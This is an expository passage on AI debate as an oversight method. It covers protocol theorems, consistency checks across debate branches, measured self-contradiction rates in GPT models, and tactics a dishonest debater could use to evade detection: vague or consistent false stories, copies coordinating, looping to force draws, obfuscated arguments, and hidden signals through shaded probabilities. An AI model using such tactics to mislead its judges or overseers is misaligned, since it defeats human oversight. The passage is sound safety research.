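### When people disagree

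Theorem 6.2 covers questions on which people may disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The reviewers want to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but they may disagree about which studies those are. For each study, Alice therefore has to estimate the probability that a person would find a flaw, and the debate records a flaw at random with that probability.

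To keep either debater from influencing this random choice, Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the result is 0.3. Suppose Alice estimated a 75% chance that a person would find a flaw. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, the debate records a flaw and moves on. As long as one of the numbers is truly random and independent of the other, the result is also random, and a dishonest debater can't control it.

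If Bob thinks an estimate is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then asks many people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her 75%. This check does not involve the copies. Nobody compares their answers with what the debaters said earlier, so this protocol does not test for self-contradiction.

Small errors in the estimates could add up over a long computation, but K limits their effect. If no probability is off by more than some small amount, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than K times that amount. In the worst case, K grows as fast as T. The theorem reduces the judge's work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and is most useful when K stays constant however long the computation is.

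An honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, and an honest Bob holds her to at most 40% when she is wrong. Running 101 independent debates and taking the majority verdict would raise the 60% to about 98%. But the fixed number of human judgements can be huge. With K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so nobody could use the protocol as written to review a few studies on caffeine. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a tighter proof might reduce this number.

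The same protocols work if Alice has to find the solution herself, for example by planning the caffeine review as well as carrying it out. She must then also justify the plan in steps that people could check. During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge's questions go to real people, so the human time needed doesn't grow with the amount of work the debaters do.

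Even when her verdict is honest, Alice also has some freedom in what else she tells the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can slightly raise or lower her estimates to signal something unrelated to the question without hurting her chances of winning. Each change reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland, Zhu and Xue propose checking several rounds together to limit this.

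### How few bits the judge has to read

Under the protocol for Theorem 5.3, the judge reads only a small part of what Alice writes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how small that part can be. They define Debate Query Complexity as the minimum number of bits the judge must read, counting both the question and the transcript, to be sure of the right answer.

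They also use "cross-examination" for a protocol in which nobody questions a copy. Alice has to evaluate a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. She writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge needs log₂ s bits to read which gate Bob chose, and three more to read that gate's output and two inputs. That makes 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

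The method also works for debates that involve more than one computation. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step the judge would take to evaluate it, and Bob points to a mistake. The judge checks only that step, without reading the debate. For any problem that a plain debate of polynomial length can settle, the judge reads a number of bits that grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the question. The converse also holds if the judge may have a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each question length.

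No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places in the question and transcript, even if each bit determines where to look next. The judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits. Choosing places at random could save at most about three bits.

Checking a million-bit question takes at least about 20 bits, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The 2026 paper concludes that it takes only around 20 however hard the problem is, but the number sure to be enough depends on the size of the circuit, and a harder problem may need a much larger circuit. Even so, the circuit would need about 10²⁹ gates to bring that number to 100 bits.

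These bits are also much easier to check than sentences. A gate has one fixed meaning, and the judge can check it without knowing what the rest of the circuit does. A sentence that Bob picks out of a long English argument may depend on definitions many pages earlier. This loss of context let the OpenAI debaters change what "the iceberg" meant. We don't know whether debates between language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts, and the 2026 paper lists this as an open problem.

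### What the results assume

All these results depend on idealised debaters and judges, though the idealisations differ. Any copies a protocol uses must answer independently. If copies could coordinate their answers after hearing the questions, the calculation for repeated questions would no longer hold. The random numbers in Theorem 6.2 would also be unsafe if a copy could learn the other number before choosing its own.

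The honest debater must also know what its opponent's copies would say, which is why Barnes wanted the two debaters to share activations. Without that knowledge, it could not find the mistake in a record that nobody has written down. When the answers are random, it must know how likely each one is. Theorem 5.3 does not assume this knowledge, because Bob can read what Alice has written.

The NEXP argument and the 2026 results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest debater with limited computing power may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The 2023 theorems require much less of the honest debater, but they apply only to computations that people could in principle check by reading every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* states this condition as "each step in the computation can be judged by humans".

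*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a newer protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, but the protocol leaves out counterarguments between the debaters. The open problems listed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) include restoring counterarguments, and cross-examination with them, without losing the protocol's advantages. AISI also asks whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help.

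The NEXP argument also relies on optimal play, although Barnes and colleagues suspect that cross-examination leaves the game without an equilibrium.

Finally, the judge must be right about the last step. Theorem 6.2 allows for people who disagree, but it treats the average of their judgements as correct and requires debaters who can predict that average very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work if people are reliably wrong about some questions. If most people misread a certain kind of contract clause, for example, a dishonest debater could rest its case on such a clause, and its copies could all give the same false answer without contradicting one another.

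## Checking consistency across branches of a debate

A judge who reads only one branch of a debate can still recognise a contradiction with another branch, because the opponent can quote an answer from a saved copy of the debater and explain why it conflicts with what the live debater says. The judge needs to understand the quotations and the explanation, but not the arguments around them.

A consistency check tests whether answers from separate contexts can all be true together. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe a general form of these checks, intended to find mistakes in models whose individual answers nobody can verify. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the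 tournament without surviving that stage. You can check this without knowing anything about Argentina's players.

In general, suppose that a relation P between some questions guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. A model f is consistent with this rule if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the questions. If P holds and Q fails, at least one of the answers is wrong, though the check does not reveal which.

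Using this method in a debate would leave the judge little to read, though Fluri and colleagues did not apply it there. The system that runs the debate can verify the quotations. The judge then has to check that the questions are related as the opponent claims and that the answers break the rule. If the debaters disagree about how the questions are related, they can debate that in the next round, as they would any other disputed sub-claim.

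The opponent has to find the contradiction, which may be much harder. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, by rotating and mirroring boards that had no pawns and no possibility of castling, which doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and in a random sample of 200,000 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 only 0.09% of the time. A search that repeatedly changed positions to increase the disagreement found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. An opponent who can predict a debater's answers should do even better, but one who can't might ask hundreds of questions and still miss a contradiction.

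### Repeated questions, linked questions and linked probabilities

The simplest check is to compare answers to the same question in two contexts, as in the iceberg example. The opponent can also reword the question for the saved copy without changing its meaning.

Repeating a question won't expose a debater whose answers never change but can't all be true. In the primes example, every copy might put 5 in both ranges and also agree that the ranges don't overlap. The opponent has to ask about all three statements and show the judge why they can't all be true.

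Debaters may also give a probability for a claim instead of asserting or denying it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) lists ten rules that the probabilities of related claims must obey. The answers in this table that break the rules are invented.

| Rule | What it requires | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 | A: 0.5; not-A: 0.7 |
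| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one claim have the same probability | A: 0.5; A reworded: 0.7 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A | A: 0.5; B: 0.4 |
| And | "A and B" is no more probable than either claim, and at least as probable as their sum minus 1 | A: 0.9; B: 0.8; both: 0.6 |
| Conditional | The probability of A, times that of B if A is true, equals that of "A and B" | A: 0.5; B if A: 0.8; both: 0.6 |

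We can treat the three statements about the number 5 in the same way. At most two of them can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. A debater who gives each of them 0.9 has a total of 2.7.

### A claim at 0.9 and its negation at 0.4

Suppose a debater gives a claim a probability of 0.9 in one branch, and a saved copy of the debater gives the claim's negation a probability of 0.4 in another. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. Whatever the right probability is, the errors in the two answers total at least 0.3, so at least one answer is off by 0.15 or more.

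Fluri and colleagues measure this kind of inconsistency as the gap between the claim's probability, 0.9, and the probability implied by its negation, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The gap is 0.3, and they count any gap above 0.2 as a "strong" violation.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by how much money someone could be sure of making by betting against the answers. Suppose a debater gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and a 40% chance of being false. The debater would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. Someone could sell the debater both tickets for $1.30 and pay out exactly one dollar, making a certain profit of 30 cents.

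Their actual measure uses a market in which prices move as the trader bets, so the profit is smaller. A trader who moves a price from a to b receives ln(b/a) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't. The best trade here moves the claim's price from 0.90 to about 0.79 and its negation's from 0.40 to about 0.21, so that they add up to 1:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
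|---|---|---|
| Trade on the claim | −13.5 cents | +76.1 cents |
| Trade on its negation | +27.0 cents | −62.6 cents |
| Total | +13.5 cents | +13.5 cents |

If the debater gives probability p to the claim and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p + q = 1, and about 0.135 for 0.9 and 0.4. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01 or more, which is roughly the profit when a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. They allow some margin because a model's answers vary from run to run, and a forecast of 48% on one run and 50% on the next is no reason to distrust the model.

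The profit measure penalizes inconsistency more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose two answers should sum to 1. The answers 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1, while 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9. Both totals are off by 0.1, so Fluri and colleagues' measure scores the pairs equally, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The larger penalty makes sense because the second pair implies that the same risk is both 1% and 11%, which are very different risks.

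Before the judge treats 0.9 and 0.4 as a contradiction, someone has to check that both answers rest on the same assumptions. The debater may have said 0.9 in a branch where both sides had accepted some statement E, while the copy was not assuming E. The copy's answer implies that the claim has a probability of 0.6 overall. The debater could reconcile the two by saying that E has a probability of 0.5, and that the claim has a probability of 0.3 if E is false:

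0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The opponent should therefore ask a copy how likely E is. If the copy answers 0.8, the cases in which E is true contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on their own. This is more than 0.6, so the excuse fails whatever the debater says about the remaining cases. Any answer above two-thirds has the same result. Paleka and colleagues include the rule behind this calculation among their ten.

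### Deciding whether two answers differ

Words are harder to compare than numbers. If a debater says "dog" in one branch and its copy says "canine" in another, a program that matches words will report a difference. This difference is irrelevant in most debates, but it matters if the debaters are arguing about whether the animal is a wolf.

One remedy is to ask for the answer in a form that leaves little choice of words. In a worked example about primes, Barnes and colleagues have the honest debater ask what "between 5 and 10" means using less-than, greater-than and equals signs. The dishonest debater replies that it means >5 and <=10. A copy that interpreted the phrase differently would have to write different symbols. But few of the concepts that cause trouble in debates can be put into symbols.

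In Barnes and colleagues' untested version for teams of two, a person makes the comparison. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate starts. The two who stay, A and B, can write unlimited notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If A suspects that B has adapted an answer to the later debate, A can challenge it. B's partner then comes back, sees only what B had said and noted up to the statement in question, and answers the same question. Team A wins the debate if A's partner correctly picks which of the two answers came from B's partner.

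If B's answer did not depend on the later debate, A's partner should find it hard to tell it from the answer B's partner gives. One debater might say "dog" and the other "canine", but that does not show which of them had seen more of the debate. If B did adapt the answer, it will probably fit the later argument better than B's partner's answer does. The test therefore detects differences that depend on context, but not differences in wording.

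As it stands, the test rewards baseless challenges, because A's partner has a 50% chance of guessing right even if the answers are identical in meaning. A dishonest team with a 10% chance of winning the debate could raise it to 50% by challenging an honest answer, even if a wrong guess meant losing at once. With AI debaters, it would be easy to repeat the test on fresh copies and require the challenger to be right in at least nine of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a guesser would pass about 1% of the time, and a partner who was right 90% of the time would pass about 74% of the time.

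A challenge can also leak information, because A's partner has to learn about the later debate to judge which answer fits it. A team whose own answers were about to conflict could make a challenge just to brief its absent partner. AI debaters could avoid this by using a new copy for each challenge and discarding it afterwards.

Readers of the proposal suggested a variant that needs only one absent partner. A asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, B and B's partner answer separately, and A wins outright if their answers differ. Because the answers are only "yes" or "no", nobody has to judge whether different words, such as "dog" and "canine", mean the same thing. But B and B's partner can agree in advance to say "yes" to everything, so their answers never differ, even if B has no settled meaning in mind.

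Randomly reversing the question makes this much riskier. Suppose a coin toss decides whether B hears "Does 'between 5 and 10' include 5?" or "Does 'between 5 and 10' exclude 5?", and another decides which version B's partner hears. Half the time they hear different versions, and two answers of "yes" then contradict each other. Always saying "yes" therefore gets them through one question half the time, and through five questions only about 3% of the time. The coin tosses must be separate, because if B and B's partner always heard opposite versions, B could always say "yes" and the partner "no", and their answers would always agree.

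The reversal fails if B and B's partner can recognise the reversed version. They could agree to say "yes" to "Is the animal a dog?" and "no" to "Is it false that the animal is a dog?", so A can only use questions that sound equally natural both ways. But A may not need the reversal, because an opponent who always says "yes" will agree to damaging claims. If A asks whether there is only one prime between 5 and 10, B must either say "yes" and give up the argument for five primes, or say "no" and contradict the partner.

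Yes-or-no questions also miss some cheating that open questions would catch. In a guessing game, B could cheat by having no word in mind and choosing one late that fits all the answers so far. B could leave a note telling the partner to pretend that there is a word, and both would say "yes" when asked whether there is one. If A asks what the word is, B and the partner will probably give different words unless B has written one down, which would stop B from changing it. A debater with no settled meaning for a term is in the same position. Open questions are better at exposing such a debater, but they bring back the problem of comparing words.

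### How often language models contradict themselves

Measurements from 2023 and 2024 give some idea of how often models break these rules, though today's models are much stronger. None were made during a debate, and the models had nothing to gain by adapting their answers.

Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They ran each question several times and took the median answer. The table gives the share of strong violations, defined as those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

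| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A if B is true to that of B if A is true | 68.6% | 58.8% |

To measure how much of this was random variation, they repeated the rewording test but asked the same question four times without rewording it. They concluded that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

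GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the simple checks but only a little better on Bayes' rule, which combines four answers. If debaters are similar to these models, opponents will have more success with contradictions that involve several answers. A weak judge will also find these contradictions the hardest to follow.

Fluri and colleagues then told the models to work out the opposite question and answer it alongside the original. GPT-4's strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

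Paleka and colleagues found something similar. They tested the consistency of eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most of them on 5,000 sets of linked questions. They also built a forecaster that adjusted each answer to fit its answers to related questions. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and its forecasts became no more accurate. This suggests that debaters trained against a fixed list of checks may learn only to pass those checks, so opponents should be free to invent new ones.

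Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little indication of accuracy. The correlation might well be weaker for debaters, because they have a reason to make false answers consistent.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model can expose another model's errors by questioning it. An "examiner" model questioned an "examinee" about a factual claim the examinee had made, asked follow-up questions for up to five turns, and then ruled the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

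They used up to 1,000 questions from each of four sets, and compared the method with simpler ones, such as asking the model whether it was sure. These are the results when GPT-3 examined its own claims three times and the majority verdict counted:

| Question set | False claims it rejected | Rejected claims that were false | F1 score | Best simpler method's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 77.9% | 80.7% | 79.3 | 56.2 |
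| TriviaQA | 72.1% | 83.1% | 77.2 | 60.1 |
| Natural Questions | 76.8% | 79.3% | 78.0 | 63.4 |
| PopQA | 71.4% | 82.2% | 76.4 | 64.9 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages before it. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure exposed only 18% to 23% of its false claims, so the examiner's questioning helped a great deal. But about one in five of the claims the examiner rejected was correct. Given the share of GPT-3's answers that were right, the examiner rejected roughly 5% of its correct answers on TriviaQA and 20% on PopQA. That would be a serious problem if each rejection meant losing a debate.

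The examiner often failed because the examinee's false answers agreed with one another. In one case, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and gave the same number when asked again. Cohen and colleagues analysed 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question falsely. They suggest that the model may have learned a set of false facts that fit together.

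The examinee also saw its earlier answers, whereas a saved copy in a debate does not know what the live debater said later. A debater that wanted to deceive could have used this memory to keep its answers consistent. GPT-3 apparently did not try to do this, so its contradictions were honest mistakes. The results therefore show that questioning can expose errors, but not that it can catch a debater trained to avoid exposure.

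### Small biases that add up

A debater might also shade every answer slightly in the same direction while keeping each within the margin allowed for honest error. Holland and colleagues showed that Alice can do this with her probability estimates in the protocol for questions on which people disagree. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, she could win honestly while hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

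Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a single estimate or the last W rounds together. When he challenges W rounds, the judge estimates the right probability for each round from fresh human judgements, subtracts it from Alice's figure, and adds up the signed differences. Honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, so their total typically grows with √W. The total error from a steady bias grows in proportion to W, so the bias is easier to detect over a longer window.

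Suppose K, which measures how sensitive the result is to small errors, is 1. A challenge to a single estimate then succeeds if the gap is at least 1/600, or about 0.0017. If Alice raises every estimate by 0.0007, each one should pass. But over 100 rounds her bias adds up to 0.07, which exceeds the limit of about 0.017 for the total.

Holland and colleagues prove that an Alice with a steady bias of this size has at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning against a Bob who uses both kinds of challenge. They also prove that an unbiased Alice defending a true answer wins at least 60% of the time, even if Bob makes baseless challenges. They did not test the check on language models.

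The check requires a great deal of work from the judge. For a window of 100 rounds, each estimate needs about twice the 20 million human judgements that a single challenge requires, for a total of about 4 billion. The check doesn't change how much work the debaters do in each round.

Even then, the guarantee with a window of 100 covers only biases of about 0.00067 or more. Holland and colleagues show that biases below about 0.0004 leave Alice's chances of winning almost unchanged, but extending the guarantee down to that level requires a window of at least 256 rounds. Alice could also raise one estimate and lower the next, leaving the total near zero. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee limits the one strategy they studied and does not keep the transcript free of hidden information.

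This check compares Alice's estimates with human judgements, not with her other answers, so it does not test for self-contradiction. It could catch a bias that all copies of a debater share, which comparing the copies with each other would not reveal.

The same arithmetic could be used to compare a debater's live answers with those of its saved copies, although Holland and colleagues do not propose this. Suppose the live debater's probabilities are on average 0.03 more favourable to its case than the copies' are, and the gap typically varies by about 0.14 between questions. A single pair of answers would be too noisy to reveal this difference. Over 400 pairs, the random error in the average gap would be only about 0.007, so an average gap of 0.03 would be hard to explain as chance. The comparison would need no human judgements, but it would work only if the copies had no information about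 which answers favoured the live debater's case.

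## Whether a dishonest debater can adapt and avoid the loss

When a contradiction loses the debate, a dishonest debater can avoid one by refusing to commit itself, staying vague, telling one false story throughout, or making an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake. Its copies might also give consistent answers without communicating. The debates discussed below combine a self-contradiction rule with cross-examination.

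### Refusing to commit

If a debater refuses to call C true or false, its opponent can quote the refusal when the debater later relies on C. The stricter Nyāya rules made refusing to answer a ground of defeat. Whether a judge can hold the debater to its refusal depends on how openly the argument uses C.

In the OpenAI format, a debater supports its position with a list of two to four claims. If C is on the list, the judge can cross it out and ask whether the remaining claims still support the position. But a debater can leave C off the list and use a claim that depends on it. Suppose the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate refuses to say whether the total volume below the waterline increases. It then argues that the ice sinks and displaces water, which spills over the rim. This argument works only if the total volume increases, but it doesn't mention that volume, so the judge may not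 see the connection.

The honest debater can ask a saved copy of its opponent whether water would go over the rim if the total volume stayed the same. If the copy says yes, the judge can probably reject that claim, because the tub would be no fuller than before. If it says no, it admits that the argument needs C. If it refuses again, the argument has no stated reason for the spill. The dishonest debater can therefore keep evading, but each refusal leaves it with fewer claims to support its argument.

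Some refusals to answer are reasonable. A reader of the proposal by Barnes and colleagues gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which is hard to answer mainly because "alive" is vague. Barnes and Christiano mention "The King of France is bald", which is awkward to call true or false when France has no king. They changed the rules so that debaters argue about which of two answers is better, not whether a claim is true. A debater can then answer that France has no king, which is better than either "yes" or "no".

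This change also makes refusals harder to abuse, because a debater who rejects a question has to offer a better answer, and the opponent can question a copy of the debater about that answer. "Neither, because the phrase could mean two volumes, and I meant the ice" gives the opponent a specific claim to attack, unlike "It's more complicated than that." A weak judge may not be able to tell whether an objection to a question is fair, but can usually tell whether the debater gave a usable answer with it.

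### Vagueness that outlasts the questions

A debater can also answer every question but stay vague by putting a new unclear term in each answer. It might explain "displacement" as "effective volume", and "effective volume" as "the volume that matters for buoyancy". The honest debater can question each answer, but the judge can read only a limited amount.

Suppose a concept has 30 details, each with two possible interpretations. It then has about a billion possible readings, and it takes 30 yes-or-no questions to single one out. At 200 characters for each question and 200 for each answer, the judge would have to read 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, to learn what one term means. Reading that much would take most of the ten minutes that OpenAI's judges had.

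The honest debater rarely needs all 30 answers, though. It only has to quote the one or two that the argument depends on, and it doesn't have to ask for the others if it can predict them. Vagueness therefore helps the dishonest debater most when a few details can't settle the debate, for instance when the argument fails on every reading but for a different reason each time, and each reason takes a page to explain.

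The debater might instead admit that a word changes meaning with context, as honest people sometimes do. Its copies could then agree, but, as with "between", the admission defeats the argument for any judge who can follow that one step.

### Telling one false story

A dishonest debater can avoid losing under a self-contradiction rule if all its copies give the same false answers. In the primes example, every copy could say that "between" includes only the upper end point. The debater would then need another prime besides 7 in the upper half of the range, and would have to offer a number like 9, which the judge can divide by 3.

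Although the debater has not contradicted itself here, it loses because staying consistent forced it to put the falsehood in one place, where the honest debater could find it and the judge could check it. The rule is much less useful if either step fails.

The judge's step can fail even when the honest debater knows which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. For example, a doctor who has seen thousands of cases may recognise a disease without being able to say how. An honest debater with this second kind of knowledge may have no smaller claim to offer the judge, while its opponent's copies keep repeating the false claim.

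Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examined consistency as a test of honesty in a setting without an opponent. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A second part of the system, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is really happening. An honest reporter translates what the system has worked out into human terms. A bad reporter predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief tampers with the camera well enough to hide the theft, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the bad one answers that it is safe. The two can give identical answers in every case that people can check, so training on those cases may produce either.

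As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing inconsistent answers. People could compare two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one where the tampering is hard to see. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case would look suspicious. But they reply that a bad reporter could learn to play the "look consistent game" by giving whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. Several incompatible stories can each be consistent, and we usually choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

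Cheating might also take little effort. What looks consistent depends mostly on how people think, so faking it need not get harder as the system's knowledge grows more complex. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from watertight, and think some consistency check might still make honesty much easier to compute than cheating. The problem remains open, and Friedl (2026) and four co-authors were still working on a precise statement of it, using diagrams of cause and effect.

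A dishonest debater faces an opponent who may know everything it knows and can tell the judge which answer to examine. A consistent false story is therefore riskier for the debater than for the reporter in the diamond vault example from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". But if the opponent can't turn its knowledge into a step the judge can check, the judge is not much better able to detect the lie than the diamond's owner is.

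### Copies that agree without communicating

Copies of one model share the same weights, so they will often answer a question the same way if they have also read the same part of the debate. This doesn't help a dishonest debater by itself, because a copy that always gives the same interpretation commits the debater to it.

The danger is that a copy might guess which branch the debate will take. The earlier claim X is true only when read as X1 and supports Y only when read as X2. If honest debaters always attacked the step from X to Y, a copy could learn to answer X2, the reading the live debater will need. Both answers would then fit that branch, and they wouldn't conflict.

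This works only if the honest debater chooses the branch before hearing the answer, because a guess can't protect the copy if its answer determines the attack. If the honest debater has to choose first and can't predict the answer, a dishonest debater whose copies all follow one fixed reading would survive about half the time, because half of the attacks would hit the part of the argument that this reading makes true.

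Questions can also reveal the branch. If honest debaters asked about displacement only when they were about to attack the spill, a copy could infer the attack from the question. Honest debaters can avoid this by asking about the same terms in every debate, before choosing where to attack. This requires nothing extra from the judge, but in a long debate the honest debater may not yet know which terms will matter.

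### A game that may have no equilibrium

A dishonest debater wants to keep its opponent from predicting which reading it will use, but it also needs its own copies to use the same one. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates who play different moves lose the game, and they can't coordinate without the other team finding out.

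If a team always plays rock, its members never mismatch, but the other team can beat it by always playing paper. If the members each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Opponents who always play rock would then win seven games out of nine and lose one.

Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own. They did not prove this for debate, but it is easy to show for the team game, because each team always has a reply that wins on average against the other's strategy. A game is a draw if both teams mismatch. If the other team sometimes mismatches, you can win all of those games by sticking to one move. In the games where they match, the average results of your three possible moves add up to zero, so at least one move breaks even or better. If they never mismatch and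 can't coordinate secretly, they must always play the same move, which you can beat.

So each team can always find a strategy that wins more games than it loses. Both teams can't win more than they lose at once, so at least one always has a reason to change strategy.

Game theorists study the same conflict in games where a player forgets its earlier choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of a "forgetful" penalty shoot-out, in which a player has to match a choice she no longer remembers while staying unpredictable to the goalkeeper. If both players choose at random, her average payoff is 0. She could raise it to 1 by always shooting to the same side, but a goalkeeper who knew her strategy would then go to that side.

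She could avoid the conflict by tossing one coin to decide both choices. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) describes such a strategy, in which the player kicks left twice or right twice with equal probability. This requires her to remember the result of the toss. A debater's copies could coordinate in the same way if they could all read a random number hidden from the opponent. Anyone running debates with cross-examination should therefore avoid giving debaters private notes or other secrets that their copies can read.

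The dishonest debater can still lose when there is no equilibrium. If the dishonest debater has no secrets, the honest debater can exploit whatever it does. Barnes and colleagues worried more about strange or unstable behaviour during training. Debaters might use reading X1 until their opponents learned to attack the step to Y, then switch to X2 until their opponents learned to attack X, and so on. A high win rate might then only show which side had adapted most recently.

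Their own argument about honesty assumes that honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time and that neither debater has to defend the wrong answer. Under those assumptions, two honest debaters are at an equilibrium, so the game can lack one only if an assumption fails.

### Playing for a draw

A losing debater may prefer that the debate has no winner. Barnes and colleagues expected that dishonest debaters might try to delay or confuse the debate, and thought cross-examination might give them new ways to do it.

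Barnes and Christiano describe one such tactic, which they call looping. When the system picks at random which debater chooses the next branch, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it is picked, so that the debate never reaches a claim small enough to judge. The debater can give the same answer every time, so it doesn't have to contradict itself. The rule that debaters give up part of their score to choose a branch was meant to stop looping.

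How well a penalty for each choice of branch discourages looping depends on its size and on what a draw is worth. Suppose a draw counts as half a win, and a debater has only a 10% chance of winning if the debate continues normally. The debater gains 40 percentage points by forcing a draw. If each choice of branch deducts one point, it can choose 40 times before the draw stops being worthwhile. A larger penalty discourages looping sooner, but the honest debater also incurs it when choosing branches to reach the mistake.

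### Obfuscated arguments

A more serious way to prevent a decision is to make an obfuscated argument, in which many plausible steps lead to a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. She was confident that the distances would be equal if no energy was lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. She could have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine, but the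 judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to anyone who could find its factors. The following version changes one detail to make the example work. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number is not prime. It must then have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater picks some number X below the square root and claims that:

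- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If it always could, it would find a factor after about a thousand rounds of halving the range. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest debater's proof must also contain a mistake, without knowing where it is.

Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater gives the same answers every time. Each claim has only one meaning, and every copy of the debater will say that neither range contains a factor. One of those answers is false, but the honest debater can't show a contradiction between them without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors, but their physics arguments had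 no such obvious sign of a problem.

In a second example, again about counting, both debaters know the total for a long range and can count short intervals exactly, but can only estimate the counts for intervals of lengths in between. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high and spreads the error evenly, so that each half is about 4 too high, each quarter about 2, and so on. The honest debater can't tell which half contains more of the error and has to choose at random. After ten rounds, the claim under dispute is on average less than 0.01 too high. By then the interval is short enough to count, and the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably correct.

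A copy could truthfully count any short interval the honest debater asked about. The answers for all 1,024 short intervals would add up to the true total and contradict the false one. But showing the contradiction takes all 1,024 answers, which is more than the judge can read. If the copies instead lied about a few intervals to make the counts add up to the false total, the honest debater would have to find those few.

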